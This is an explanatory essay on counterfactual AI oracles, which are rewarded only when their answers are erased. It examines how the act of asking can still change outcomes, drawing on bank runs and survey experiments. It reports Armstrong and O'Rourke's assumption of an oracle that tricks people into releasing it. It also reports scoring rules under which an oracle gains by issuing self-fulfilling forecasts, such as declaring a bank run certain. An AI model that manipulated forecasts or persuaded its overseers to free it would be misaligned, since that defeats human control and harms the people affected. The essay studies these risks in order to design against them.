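# How asking an AI oracle can change events even when its answer is erased

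## What is a counterfactual oracle, and what does erasing its answer remove?

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. Researchers have discussed oracles for well over a decade as a way to get some use out of a very capable AI without letting it act. In a recent example, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor whose training never uses the consequences of its published answers as a signal.

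If an oracle is asked about something its readers can influence, its published answer becomes one of the causes of the outcome it describes. The counterfactual oracle is designed to deal with this. Its operators score it only when a random device has hidden its answer from everyone, so the best-scoring answer is a forecast of what happens if nobody reads the answer. Hiding the answer stops its content from affecting the world, but people may still know that somebody asked, and the formulas behind the design leave open whether asking changes anything.

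### Why a score for accuracy can favour self-fulfilling answers

The problem is older than computing. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, traces it to a long debate among economists and philosophers over whether anyone can predict social events at all, because a public prediction can cause its own success or failure. In AI the standard example is a bankruptcy. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, imagine a respected question-answering system that forecasts a company's collapse within the week. Investors lose confidence, the company collapses, and the forecast is scored as correct.

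A forecast is a fixed point if it is accurate once people have acted on it. If f(p) is the probability of an event after people have read the forecast p, then p is a fixed point when f(p) = p. There can be several fixed points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. In this example f has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Any of the three would be accurate if published, but a run is much more likely if the AI publishes 90% than if it publishes 10%.

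The usual tool for getting honest forecasts is a proper scoring rule, a formula that compares the forecast with the outcome and gives the highest expected score to forecasters who report what they believe. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, as in the bank example, the rule can reward a false forecast. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a standard proper rule, announcing a 10% or 90% chance of a run earns an expected score of 0.82, and announcing 60% earns 0.52. Announcing that a run is certain earns 0.892, the most of any forecast. That forecast is slightly false, because the true probability of a run after the announcement is 94.6%, and it is also the worst forecast for the bank.

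The problem extends beyond this example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the honest report gets the top score) has cases where the best-scoring report is not a fixed point, even when exactly one fixed point exists. Under fairly mild conditions on f, a best-scoring report short of complete certainty is almost never a fixed point. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise finds that such rules fail to deter manipulation in yes-or-no forecasts.

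### The design, step by step

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) deliberately assume the worst about the oracle. They assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises its reward, and that at least one of its possible outputs would persuade or trick people into releasing the oracle, which would bring it the largest reward available. An oracle simply rewarded for accuracy would then give that output. They propose the counterfactual oracle as an alternative.

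1. The users ask about a quantity F that a machine can later measure, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle produces an output o, its forecast of F.
3. With some small probability an erasure event E occurs. The oracle cannot tell beforehand whether it will.
4. If E does not occur, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only afterwards does anyone read o.
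5. If E does occur, nobody ever reads o. An automatic scorer stores it, waits for F to take its value in the real world, and then pays out S(F,o), where S is a proper scoring rule.

The oracle's reward is R = I_E·S(F,o), where I_E is 1 if its answer is erased and 0 if it is not.

The oracle maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer o = m, where m = E(F|E) is the expected value of F given erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke build their scoring rules from any strictly convex, differentiable function g, by setting S(F,o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). With g(o) = o², this penalizes ordinary squared error, apart from a term the oracle cannot influence. The oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased, so its expected reward is the probability of erasure times g(o) + (m − o)g′(o). That last expression is the height at m of the tangent to g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its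 tangents except where they touch, so the expression is at most g(m), and equals g(m) only when o = m.

The argument treats m as a fixed number, although in the bank example the number changed with the forecast. Here m is fixed because nobody reads o on erased occasions, so E(F|E,o) = E(F|E) for every o the oracle might produce. The equation has to be read from the oracle's side, as a statement about what would follow from each output it could give. To an outsider who knows less than the oracle, a good forecast is still evidence about F, whether or not anyone acts on it. The oracle also has no incentive to give an output that would trick people into a release, since an output can earn a reward only when nobody reads it.

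The design depends on several conditions. The scorer must be impossible to manipulate, and each episode must be independent, so that the oracle has nothing to gain from later ones. Users must not ask a second oracle a question whose answer was erased, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Whatever the question is about must also occur when the answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that doctors who ask whether a treatment will work learn something useful only if they actually test the treatment when the answer is erased.

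### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the design with an experiment in which a simple neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the answer is erased, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i. When investors and customers read the forecast, the company makes 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if a company would make 6 with the answer erased, and people read a forecast of 6, it makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

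The network learns only from erased episodes, and its squared error on those falls to zero. Its error on the episodes that people read stays above zero, and more training would not help, because the network has already learned to predict what happens when nobody reads the forecast. For a company that makes 6 in that case, it forecasts 6. When people do read the forecast, the outcome differs from it by 1.8. This gap is the content effect, the change in the outcome caused by people reading the answer. If the questions fall evenly on all 26 companies, the mean squared error on read episodes should settle a little above 19.

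An accurate public forecast for this company would have to be the fixed point, the number x for which 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x = x, which is 10.5. The answer 6 is of little use to someone who wants to know what the company will actually earn.

Heitzig makes this a general objection to counterfactual questions. He argues that once you have read the answer, the premise that nobody reads it is false, so the answer describes the wrong world. He is right about the companies, but the objection is much weaker when people ask in order to prevent something. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of users who ask an oracle about future risks and hope that their own reaction will prove the forecast wrong. These users want the oracle to describe the world in which nobody heard the warning.

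The experiment shows that the two errors can diverge, as its designers intended, but it is weak evidence. They *stipulated* the profit of 26 − i in the erased case. In the simulation, a company's profit cannot depend on whether anyone asked about it, so the result provides no evidence about the effects of asking.

### The same design as a diagram and as a training procedure

Causal influence diagrams help show what erasure removes. Their arrows run from causes to effects, and they have special nodes for a system's decision and its reward. For an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to the reward, so the answer can raise the reward by changing the world.

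*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, a diagram with two copies of the world. In the actual world, people read the answer and it affects what happens. In the other copy, drawn with dashed nodes, nobody reads it. The reward depends on the answer and the dashed copy. Because it no longer depends on the actual world, the oracle loses its incentive to influence that world.

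Everitt, Ortega and colleagues describe the procedure that puts this into practice. After the user submits the question, someone tosses a biased coin. In read mode (heads), people read the answer and the reward is always zero, which cuts the arrows into the reward. In reward mode (tails), nobody reads the answer and a machine later gives a reward of 1 if it is right or −1 if it is wrong, which cuts the arrow from the answer to the world. The system therefore can't increase its reward by influencing the world through its answer.

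In machine-learning terms, according to Wei Dai (2019) in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, erasure just means that the current episode has been picked for training. The oracle keeps learning while in use, a random subset of its questions become training examples, and the correct answers to those questions come from a process that its output cannot affect.

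The reason for picking at random comes from Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, in which the system answers before he decides whether the case will count as training data. If the system cannot predict that choice, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the cases people use, so a system that behaves well on the first must behave well on the second. This guarantee covers the questions the system receives and how it behaves, but what happens in the world afterwards can differ a good deal between the two kinds of case, as the companies show.

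Training examples come only from occasions when somebody asked the oracle a question. Wei Dai explicitly allows people to look at the question while they work out the correct answer, as long as they do not see the oracle's answer.

Some uses of the design depend on people knowing that the answer was erased. Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, an offer of prize money for good questions, suggests how a funder might choose among many research projects. The funder commits in advance to pick two teams at random if the answer is erased, pay both for a year and compare their results. The oracle must name the team it expects to do best in such comparisons. If the answer is erased, the funder has still asked a question, knows that the answer is gone, and spends a year carrying out a plan made for that case.

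### What the equation proves

Now suppose that, in the company example, word of a coming forecast makes customers put off their orders, which lowers each company's profit by 1 whether or not the forecast ever appears. In erased episodes, company i now makes 25 − i. The network trains on those profits, and its error on erased episodes falls to zero as before. For the company that used to make 6, it now answers 5.

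The equation E(F|E,o) = E(F|E) still holds exactly, because no customer saw the oracle's output, so no output it could have chosen would have changed what they did. But if nobody had asked, the company would have made 6, which is 1 more than it did. This difference is residual influence, the change in the outcome caused by the consultation when nobody reads the answer. The consultation includes deciding to ask, asking and waiting, as well as what other people know of it. Residual influence can't be detected from the training record either, because the record contains no unasked questions for comparison.

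Properly drawn diagrams show this too. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues' rule is that an accurate diagram should have a path of arrows from one thing to another whenever changing the first from outside could affect the second. So if asking can change events, there must be an arrow from the question to the state of the world, in both the dashed copy and the actual one. Erasure cuts the arrow leaving the answer but not the one leaving the question, which the user submitted before the coin toss.

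Armstrong and O'Rourke describe their oracle's output as the expected value of F in a world where nobody ever saw the prediction, which matches the equation. When they discuss a second oracle, however, they say the users want the value F would have had without either oracle's influence. For a single oracle, E(F|E) meets this stronger requirement only if asking the question does not itself affect F, and the proof has no premise about whether it does.

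## How can a consultation change events when nobody reads the answer?

If asking affects F, it does so mainly through people who know about the question. They can take the request as a sign of trouble, act on a guess at the answer, put off decisions while they wait for it, or react when it isn't released. The literature on self-fulfilling forecasts tends to overlook these people because it divides predictions into public and private ones. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) describes a private prediction as one that in principle cannot influence outcomes, perhaps because it is hidden in a desk drawer. But people can still know that somebody asked for a forecast when its content is hidden.

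### Taking the question as a sign of trouble

In September 2007 the British mortgage bank Northern Rock approached the Bank of England for emergency funding. As MacKinnon and Cumbers recount in *Introducing Economic Geography*, the BBC broke the news late on the 13th, and early the next morning account-holders were queuing to withdraw their money. It was the first run on a British bank since 1866. News of the central bank's help did not calm them. Central Banking's *Northern Rock shows fallibility of communication* quotes Gary Stern, president of the Minneapolis Federal Reserve, as saying that the announcement of support "had the opposite effect" because it reinforced doubts about Northern Rock's solvency.

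Northern Rock was asking for money, not a forecast, and the BBC also reported that the bank was in serious trouble, so the case can't show how much of the run came from the request alone. It does show that a request to an authority can become news about whoever it concerns. Liberty Street Economics' *Is There Discount Window Stigma in the United Kingdom?* (2016) describes a similar worry from that summer, when the media reported that Barclays had borrowed from the Bank of England. The fear was that markets had begun to see such borrowing as a sign of financial weakness, which economists call stigma. It is unclear how much harm stigma does. Scott (2026) writes in *Stigma and the Discount Window* that research is still needed on whether stigma is what keeps banks from borrowing at the Federal Reserve's discount window, and whether their reluctance makes runs more likely.

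A psychology experiment comes closer to an erased answer. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, played taped interviews to male students. In some interviews the questions probed for extroversion (what would you do to liven things up at a party?), and in others for introversion. One group heard only the questions, then rated the woman being interviewed from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more extroverted.

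Students who heard only the extrovert questions rated her 4.98 on average, those who heard only the introvert questions rated her 3.77, and a control group that heard no tape rated her 4.40. The students who heard only questions considered them biased and expected her replies to reflect the questions more than her personality, but their ratings of her still followed the questions. Swann and colleagues explain that, by a rule of conversation, listeners assume people have grounds for the questions they ask. However, the experiment measured opinions about a stranger, and the students had no savings at stake.

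### Acting on a guess

Suppose an oracle has a good record, and traders learn that somebody has asked it to predict a company's share price three months ahead. The random device erases the answer. Traders who expect the figure was high can still buy the shares, and their buying raises the price. The oracle has leaked no information, because the traders relied on what they already knew about the company and how the oracle tends to answer. If each trader also tries to guess what the others are guessing, the oracle's forecast and the traders' guesses have to be solved for together.

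The guess doesn't have to be good. *Essential Countermeasures for Bank Runs* (Nagaoka and Takemura, 2009) describes a run on Toyokawa Shinkin Bank, a soundly managed Japanese bank. It began with high school girls joking about the bank. The jokes turned into a rumour that the bank was badly run, and five days later depositors were withdrawing their money, including 490 million yen in 1,650 transactions at a single branch. The run ended when a finance official and a Bank of Japan manager jointly vouched for the bank.

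In another of their cases, a woman sent an e-mail claiming that the Bank of Saga would go bankrupt on 26 December 2003. About 200 people were queuing at its cash machines by the evening of the 25th, and others joined because they saw the queue. Withdrawals on the day of the run were 19 billion yen higher than on the same day a year earlier.

Neither run started with a question to an authority, so they are evidence for only part of this route, which is that unfounded beliefs can drain a sound bank of cash. Depositors would probably find a rumor that began with a question to a respected oracle more convincing than one that began with a schoolgirl's joke.

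### Waiting for an answer that never comes

Some people will wait for the answer before they decide, without inferring or guessing anything. Suppose a builders' association asks an oracle what steel will cost in three months, and its members hold back their orders until they hear the reply. If enough of them do this, the price of steel falls while they wait.

The counterfactual design can make this wait much longer when the answer is erased, which is also when the oracle is trained. Normally the builders might have their figure within a day. After an erasure they never get it, and because users mustn't put an erased question to a second oracle, the builders may have to wait the full three months until the steel price is known. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that users can start another oracle as soon as the previous one terminates, which happens immediately unless there has been an erasure. An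 erasure may therefore delay other questions too.

Suppose the builders hold back ten tonnes of orders a day while they wait for the reply. If it arrives after one day, the consultation delays ten tonnes. If the device erases the reply and nobody tells the builders, the consultation could delay 900 tonnes over ninety days. Real builders would give up sooner because they have houses to finish, but anyone still waiting on the second day would not be waiting if the answer had arrived.

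The oracle learns only from occasions when its answer is erased, so it learns to forecast a steel price affected by the long wait for an answer. That wait is over by the time anyone reads one of its forecasts. Erased occasions can therefore involve more anticipation (what people believe or do because they expect an answer) than occasions when the forecast is used, so training may select the occasions on which anticipation lasts longest. This follows from the design's timetable, and the size of the difference would depend on how patient people are.

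### Reacting to the silence

The operators could end the wait by announcing the erasure straight away, but then people have an announcement to react to.

Politicians can draw attention by avoiding a question. Clayman (2001), in *Answers and Evasions*, recalls that George W. Bush's less than forthcoming answers about cocaine use early in his 2000 campaign were followed by a wave of stories about the evasion itself. Even when journalists let an evasion pass, viewers who notice it try to explain it to themselves.

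Bush chose not to answer, whereas an erasure is random and carries no information about the subject of the question. But outsiders have to take the operators' word for that. Suppose a regulator uses an oracle whose answers are alarming 4% of the time, and the device erases one answer in a hundred. Depositors suspect that the regulator would suppress any alarming answer and blame the device. In 10,000 consultations, they would expect 100 genuine erasures and about 396 false ones. They would then reasonably be frightened by an erasure notice, since they would expect roughly four in five to conceal an alarming answer. If the device erased one answer in ten, that share would fall below a third. Rare erasure lets users read most of the answers, but it makes a genuine notice harder to believe.

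Users sometimes plan how they will react if the oracle gives no answer. In one entry to *Contest*, they promise that if the oracle stays silent, they will watch events for a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle's task is to predict that message. In the discussion that followed, one participant proposed that users who lose an answer should stop consulting oracles for as many days as the forecast was meant to cover, while living on "erasure insurance". If users keep such promises, the erasure itself changes events, and an accurate oracle has to account for those changes.

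### Three conditions for the same question

To separate these effects from the effect of reading, compare three ways in which the same situation could continue:

- N: nobody asks the question.
- E: somebody asks, and the device erases the answer.
- R: somebody asks, and people read the answer.

Y_N, Y_E and Y_R denote the outcome under each condition, or its probability if it is a yes-or-no event. We compare the same bank or company on the same day, with everything identical up to the moment when somebody would decide to ask. Only one of the three conditions happens, so the outcomes under the other two are counterfactual.

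Residual influence is Y_E − Y_N, and the content effect is Y_R − Y_E. Their sum, Y_R − Y_N, is the total effect of consulting the oracle and reading its answer.

These differences are meaningful only if Y_E and Y_N are specified precisely. Y_E may depend on whether the operators announce erasures. Y_N depends on what the users do instead of asking, so it has to reflect what they would otherwise have done. Y_N must also exist, and it doesn't for the message in the contest entry, because nobody would write that message unless somebody had first consulted the oracle.

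The content effect, Y_R − Y_E, also includes the effect of ending the builders' wait for the forecast. Even if they learned nothing new from reading it, they would then place the orders they had been holding back, and the price would move.

### A regulator asks about a bank

Suppose a regulator asks a counterfactual oracle whether a certain bank will fail within a month. If nobody asked, the chance of failure would be 4%. If the regulator asks and the device erases the answer, the chance is 9%, because word of the question gets out, some depositors move their money, and a few lenders delay renewing their loans until they hear more. If everyone reads the answer, the chance is 12%, because a published forecast of 9% frightens more people.

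| Condition | Chance of failure | Failures among 1,000 such banks |
|---|---|---|
| N: nobody asks | 4% | 40 |
| E: somebody asks, answer erased | 9% | 90 |
| R: somebody asks, answer read | 12% | 120 |

The residual influence is 5 percentage points and the content effect is 3.

The oracle reports 9%, the chance of failure on erased occasions. Under the squared-error rule, reporting 9% gives an expected penalty of 0.0819, compared with 0.0844 for 4% and 0.0828 for 12%. Even an oracle that had all three percentages would report 9%.

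The 9% forecast is correct under the scoring rule, but the regulator probably wanted to know something else. Suppose it takes over any bank that has more than a 5% chance of failing when left alone. This bank has a 4% chance, so it should keep its independence. If the regulator treats 9% as a measure of the bank's health, it will seize the bank and blame the bank's finances for a risk that came mostly from the inquiry. The 9% also understates the bank's chance of failing once people have read the forecast, which is 12%.

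The training record would not reveal the mistake, since on erased occasions nine of every hundred banks given a 9% chance would fail.

### When the question is only evidence

Comparing banks that the regulator asked about with banks that it didn't won't isolate residual influence, because regulators ask about banks that worry them, and those banks fail more often whether or not anyone asks. If 9% of the first group failed on erased occasions and 4% of the second, the difference would match the 5 points in the example, but it would partly reflect which banks the regulator chose to ask about.

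Suppose one lottery ticket in a million wins, and after the draw some ticket holders ask an oracle whether they have won. Half of all winners ask, and one loser in a thousand does. Given that somebody asked, the chance that they won is about one in 2,000, which is 500 times the chance for a random ticket. P(event | asked) is therefore far higher than P(event), even though asking has no causal effect on the result because the draw is already over.

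The oracle reports 9% under either explanation, but the two explanations have opposite implications for the regulator. If the figure is high because the regulator asks about weak banks, then 9% is the right forecast for this bank if left alone, and the regulator should act on it. If it is high because the question frightened depositors, the bank, left alone, is safer than the forecast suggests.

The comparison can also mislead in the other direction. Zezulka and Genin discuss a model, based on a study from Pittsburgh, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. A history of asthma lowered the predicted risk because doctors had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than other patients. A regulator might likewise send inspectors to every bank it asks about. If the inspectors rescue many of them, those banks could fail less often than the rest,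 and asking would look harmless or even protective, although it frightened depositors.

### Choosing the questions by lot

Two different stories about 1,000 banks can produce the same records. In the first, all the banks are alike, and asking about a bank raises its chance of failing from 4% to 9%, even though the answer is erased. In the second, asking changes nothing, but the regulator asks about exactly the 100 weak banks, which fail 9% of the time, while the others fail 4% of the time. The records can distinguish the stories only if the regulator chooses which banks to ask about by lot. The chosen banks would then be expected to fail more often than the others only in the first story.

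| | Regulator picks: asked | Regulator picks: not asked | Lot picks: asked | Lot picks: not asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking causes failures | 9% | 4% | 9% | 4% |
| Asking changes nothing | 9% | 4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

With a lottery, weak banks are equally likely to land in either group, so any difference between the groups, apart from chance, must come from the asking. Statisticians could instead compare banks with similar accounts, but that works only if the accounts contain everything that made the regulator suspicious. If a rumour also made the regulator suspicious, the comparison would be unreliable. Only random assignment makes the groups comparable without requiring statisticians to know the regulator's reasons.

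The coin toss in the procedure of Everitt, Ortega and colleagues comes after the question, so it randomizes only whether somebody reads the answer. This gives a fair comparison of E with R, and a fair estimate of the content effect if somebody also records what happens when the answer is read. It can't isolate the effect of asking, because somebody asked every question in both groups.

By the standard formula, an experiment on asking would need about 380 banks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 9% and 4% at the usual 5% significance level. Condition E includes only the occasions when the answer is erased. If the device erased one answer in a hundred, the regulator would have to ask about 38,000 questions to collect 380 erasures, so the experimenters would need to erase answers far more often than usual.

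Fear also spreads between banks. Nagaoka and Takemura describe how a verbal slip by Japan's finance minister in March 1927 set off a run on Tokyo Watanabe Bank, when depositors were already nervous about banks holding bad earthquake debts. Thirty-two banks suspended operations in March and April. If a question about one bank can frighten another bank's customers, the banks nobody asked about are affected too, and comparing them with the banks that were asked about will understate the effect. The lottery would have to select whole regions or periods in which no questions are asked.

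The hardest problem is that a lottery can remove the effect it is meant to measure. In a second experiment, Swann and colleagues told listeners that the interviewer's questions had been drawn from a fishbowl. Listeners who heard only the questions then stopped drawing conclusions from them. Similarly, depositors who know that the regulator picks banks at random have no reason to worry when it picks theirs. An openly random experiment might therefore show no residual influence, even though the regulator's next ordinary question could start a run.

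A better experiment would choose by lot among the banks that the regulator already suspects and wants to ask about. The public would know that the regulator asks only about banks it suspects, so a question would still look like a sign of trouble. The list of suspected banks it didn't ask about would have to stay secret, since a bank whose name leaked would no longer be in condition N.

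## How large are the effects of being asked, of waiting and of expected announcements?

Since 1980, psychologists have measured one kind of residual influence by asking people whether they expect to vote, give blood or buy a car, and later checking whether they behaved differently from people who weren't asked. They call the difference the question-behaviour effect. It was above 20 percentage points in the first experiments, but much closer to zero in the largest and most careful later ones. Economists have studied the effects of waiting, but mostly for announcements that arrive on schedule, so their results are harder to apply to an erased answer.

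### Asking students whether they would vote

In 1980 the psychologist S. J. Sherman asked a group of people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. 49% predicted that they would, and 31% of the group agreed when asked to do it. Among people who had made no prediction, only 4% agreed. The group's forecast was 18 points too high, but it would have been 45 points too high if making it had not changed people's behavior. Sherman called such errors self-erasing.

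Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, tried the same thing on the American election of November 1984. The evening before, callers telephoned students in Ohio State University dormitories who had registered on campus. They asked each student where the polling place was and when it opened, and told those who didn't know. The caller then drew a slip of paper to decide whether to ask if the student expected to vote or not. Students who said yes also had to give their most important reason.

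All 32 students who were asked whether they would vote said yes. Official rolls confirmed that 26 of them (81%) did, compared with 16 of the 28 students who weren't asked (57%). Two students in each group claimed to have voted somewhere else. The gap is between 23 and 25 percentage points, depending on how those four are treated.

This design isolates the effect of the question well because both groups got the phone call and the practical information. But the sample was small. By the usual formula, a 95% confidence interval for the 24-point gap runs from about 1 point to about 47. Greenwald and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not significant at the 5% level under a stricter version of their test. A month earlier, they had run a related experiment with 62 students who hadn't yet registered to vote. Registration was about 10 points higher among those asked whether they expected to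 register, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### The same question in larger trials

Smith, Gerber and Orlich (2003), in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, repeated the experiment with people more representative of the American electorate and found no evidence of the effect. According to a summary by the research centre J-PAL, *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, they reached 1,160 registered voters in a New England town just before the March 2000 presidential primary. Interviewers assigned the voters to four groups by drawing cards. One group predicted whether they would vote, another gave a reason for voting, a third did both, and the control group answered two demographic questions.

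Smith and colleagues used the four groups to separate the effect of making a prediction from that of giving a reason, which the Ohio experiment had combined. Turnout did not change significantly with either one or with both. People who had voted irregularly in the past responded no more than anyone else.

If the cards split the voters evenly, each group had about 290 people, and chance alone could easily produce differences of up to eight points. An effect as large as the one in Ohio would almost certainly have shown up, but an effect of three points could have gone unnoticed.

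In *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, Nickerson and Rogers (2010) looked for effects that small in a much bigger trial. Before the 2008 primary, they randomly assigned the households of 287,228 registered Democrats in Pennsylvania to different groups. Most people got no call. Two groups of 19,411 people each were assigned a call reminding them of the election and their duty to vote, and in one of these groups the call also asked whether they intended to vote. Turnout was 42.9% among people who got no call, 42.8% in the reminder-only group and 43.4% in the group with the question.

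The callers reached only about a quarter of the people on their lists. Nickerson and Rogers estimated the effect on those who heard the question by adjusting the half-point difference for the share reached. The result was 2.0 points with a standard error of 1.5, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 5 points. If the question had worked as well as it seemed to in Ohio, it would have raised turnout in the whole group by about six points.

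For an oracle, comparing the two groups on the call lists is more useful, because they differ only in the question. The gap between them is 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.5.

| Trial | People | Turnout with the question | Turnout without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and colleagues, 1984 election | 60 | 81% | 57% |
| Smith and colleagues, 2000 primary | 1,160 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
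| Nickerson and Rogers, 2008 primary | 287,228 | 43.4% | 42.9% (no call), 42.8% (reminder only) |

In a third group, Nickerson and Rogers had callers also ask what time people would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout rose by 4.1 points among those reached. It rose by 9.1 points among people who were the only eligible voter in their household and did not rise in larger households, perhaps because people who live with other voters had already talked through their plans. A question that makes someone work out a plan may have a larger effect than one that only asks for a yes or no. The trial was not precise enough to settle this, because the 4.1-point rise and the 2.0-point rise from the yes-or-no question are well within each other's margins of error.

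### Asking people what they will buy

Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993), in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior*, found that people asked once whether they intended to buy a car or a personal computer were more likely to buy one afterwards. A news item from NYU Stern, the business school where Morwitz worked, quotes a magazine's report that the study had more than 40,000 participants and that car purchases rose 35% among people asked whether they would buy a car within six months (*Professor Vicki Morwitz's joint research on decision making is referenced*). This increase is relative, so if 20 people in 1,000 would have bought a car anyway, asking adds seven more buyers.

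Repeated asking had a different effect. People who had little intention of buying became less likely to buy the more often they were asked.

Morwitz and Fitzsimons (2004), in *The Mere-Measurement Effect*, studied why asking people about their intentions changes what they do, using Canadian chocolate bars that American shops didn't sell. They had 285 students read about five brands, and asked some of them how likely they would be to try a Canadian bar if they could get one in the United States. At the end each student chose a bar to keep. The general question made students more likely to choose a brand if they had a good opinion of it fresh in their minds, and less likely if the fresh opinion was bad. If this carries over to banks, asking depositors whether they plan to move their money would make the contented ones a little more likely to stay and the nervous ones a little more likely to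 leave, and these effects could cancel out in the average.

Purchase studies also have the selection problem found in the regulator's records. Companies choose which customers to survey, and the customers choose whether to reply. Anderson, Hansen and Tripathi (2016) used data from a direct-marketing firm that regularly surveys its customers, and found that failing to correct for these two choices exaggerates the effect of answering a survey on how often people buy.

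People's intentions also track their purchases more closely when they have been surveyed, which matters for anyone who trains a forecaster on people it has asked about. In an article for the website MarketingProfs, the marketing researchers Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz report on customers of a French online grocer and on American buyers of cars and computers. The correlation between predicted intentions and purchases was 58% higher among surveyed consumers than among similar consumers who had not been surveyed. At the grocer, one extra point on a five-point intention scale was associated with €52.71 more profit per customer in the surveyed group and €23.95 more in the other.

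A forecaster trained only on surveyed customers would learn that each point of intention is worth about €53, more than double the figure for customers who weren't surveyed. A counterfactual oracle could make the same kind of error, because it also learns only from occasions when somebody asked.

### What the pooled studies show

Several teams have combined experiments on all kinds of behaviour, expressing the effect in standard deviations so that they can average results for flossing and blood donation together. Wood, Conner and colleagues pooled 116 tests in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (2015) and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Wilding, Conner and colleagues pooled 94 tests with 116,087 participants in *The question-behaviour effect* (2016) and found 0.14. They compared this with two other reviews, one by Rodrigues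 and colleagues that covered only health behaviour, and one by Spangenberg and colleagues. The Spangenberg review covered 104 studies and more than two million participants, according to UCI News' *Will you cast a presidential ballot on Nov. 8?* (2016).

| Review | Average effect | After correction for unpublished studies |
|---|---|---|
| Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015 | 0.09 | |
| Wood and colleagues, 2015 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
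| Spangenberg and colleagues, 2016 | 0.28 | |
| Wilding and colleagues, 2016 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

If half of all people would do something anyway, an effect of 0.24 would raise that share to about 61% by a standard conversion, and an effect of 0.08 would raise it to just under 54%.

The last column corrects for publication bias. Small experiments with disappointing results often go unpublished, so the small experiments that are published tend to show inflated effects. Wood and colleagues estimated that 18 tests were missing for this reason, and Wilding and colleagues estimated 20.

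Wilding and colleagues also graded each test for risk of bias on six points, such as whether the allocation was properly random and whether the researchers reported all their outcomes. The 27 tests that passed on every point had an average effect of 0.07, compared with 0.20 for the other 67. Even two million participants can't correct for this difference, because adding people to a biased test doesn't make it less biased. For ordinary people outside a laboratory, 0.07 is the most believable of these averages.

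In seven of the studies, the effect can be calculated either for everybody who was due to get the questions or only for the people who completed them. It is 0.08 for everybody and 0.42 for the completers. Part of the gap arises because questions can't affect people who never read them, which lowers the average for everybody. But people who fill in a questionnaire about giving blood are probably keener donors to begin with, so the higher figure probably reflects their keenness as well as the effect of the questions.

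The effects behind these averages also differ widely between behaviours. In Wilding and colleagues' data the effect was 0.61 for flossing (only three tests), 0.18 for purchases, and 0.06 for voting, which is too small to tell apart from zero. Questions about drinking had no clear effect on drinking. The effect was larger in students than in other people and much larger in laboratory studies than in community studies, and it faded over time.

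Nobody has established why the effect occurs. A question may bring an existing attitude to mind, make people uneasy about the gap between what they do and what they think they should do, or lead them to mentally rehearse the act. Wood and colleagues tested all three explanations against the pooled data and found little support for any. Because the cause is unknown, it is risky to apply the estimates to new settings.

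### Is an erased answer like a telephone survey?

Each of the 32 students in Ohio supplied an answer by telling a stranger they would vote, and then had that statement to live up to. People whose oracle's answer has been erased have no such answer, although they resemble the voters in these experiments in receiving no forecast from anyone else. To test the effect of a truly missing answer, an experiment would have to ask the question and stop people from replying, even to themselves, which is hardly possible when the question is about their own plans.

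A consultation also usually puts its question to the oracle rather than to the people whose behaviour might change. When a regulator asks an oracle whether a bank will fail, the depositors hear about it second-hand, if at all. All three proposed explanations of the question-behaviour effect require people to think about their own conduct because someone has asked them about it. Depositors who learn of an inquiry are more likely to draw conclusions about the bank than to reflect on their own conduct.

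The survey results apply almost directly to consultations that include a survey. Suppose a carmaker surveys 10,000 drivers to collect data for an oracle's forecast of next year's sales. Even if the device erases the forecast, the drivers have still thought about buying a car, and some of them may buy one as a result. A small positive effect is a fair guess, and it would shrink over the following months. It would also be limited to those 10,000 drivers, so national sales would barely change.

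The survey results give only a sense of scale for the earlier bank example. There, the inquiry raised the chance of failure from 4% to 9%, which is an effect of nearly 0.5 by the same conversion as before. That is about seven times the average from the most careful tests. An effect of that average size, 0.07, would raise the chance from 4% to about 4.5%.

The sevenfold difference doesn't show that the example is exaggerated, because a depositor who leaves gives the next one a reason to follow. The survey experiments measure individuals who respond separately, and most of them gave people no such reason to follow one another. A student who decides to vote, for instance, doesn't make her neighbour's vote more urgent. The experiments do rule out the idea that merely asking people a question reliably changes what they do by 20 points or more. Effects that large would have to come from what people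 infer from the consultation or from how they react to one another.

### Waiting for an announcement that everybody expects

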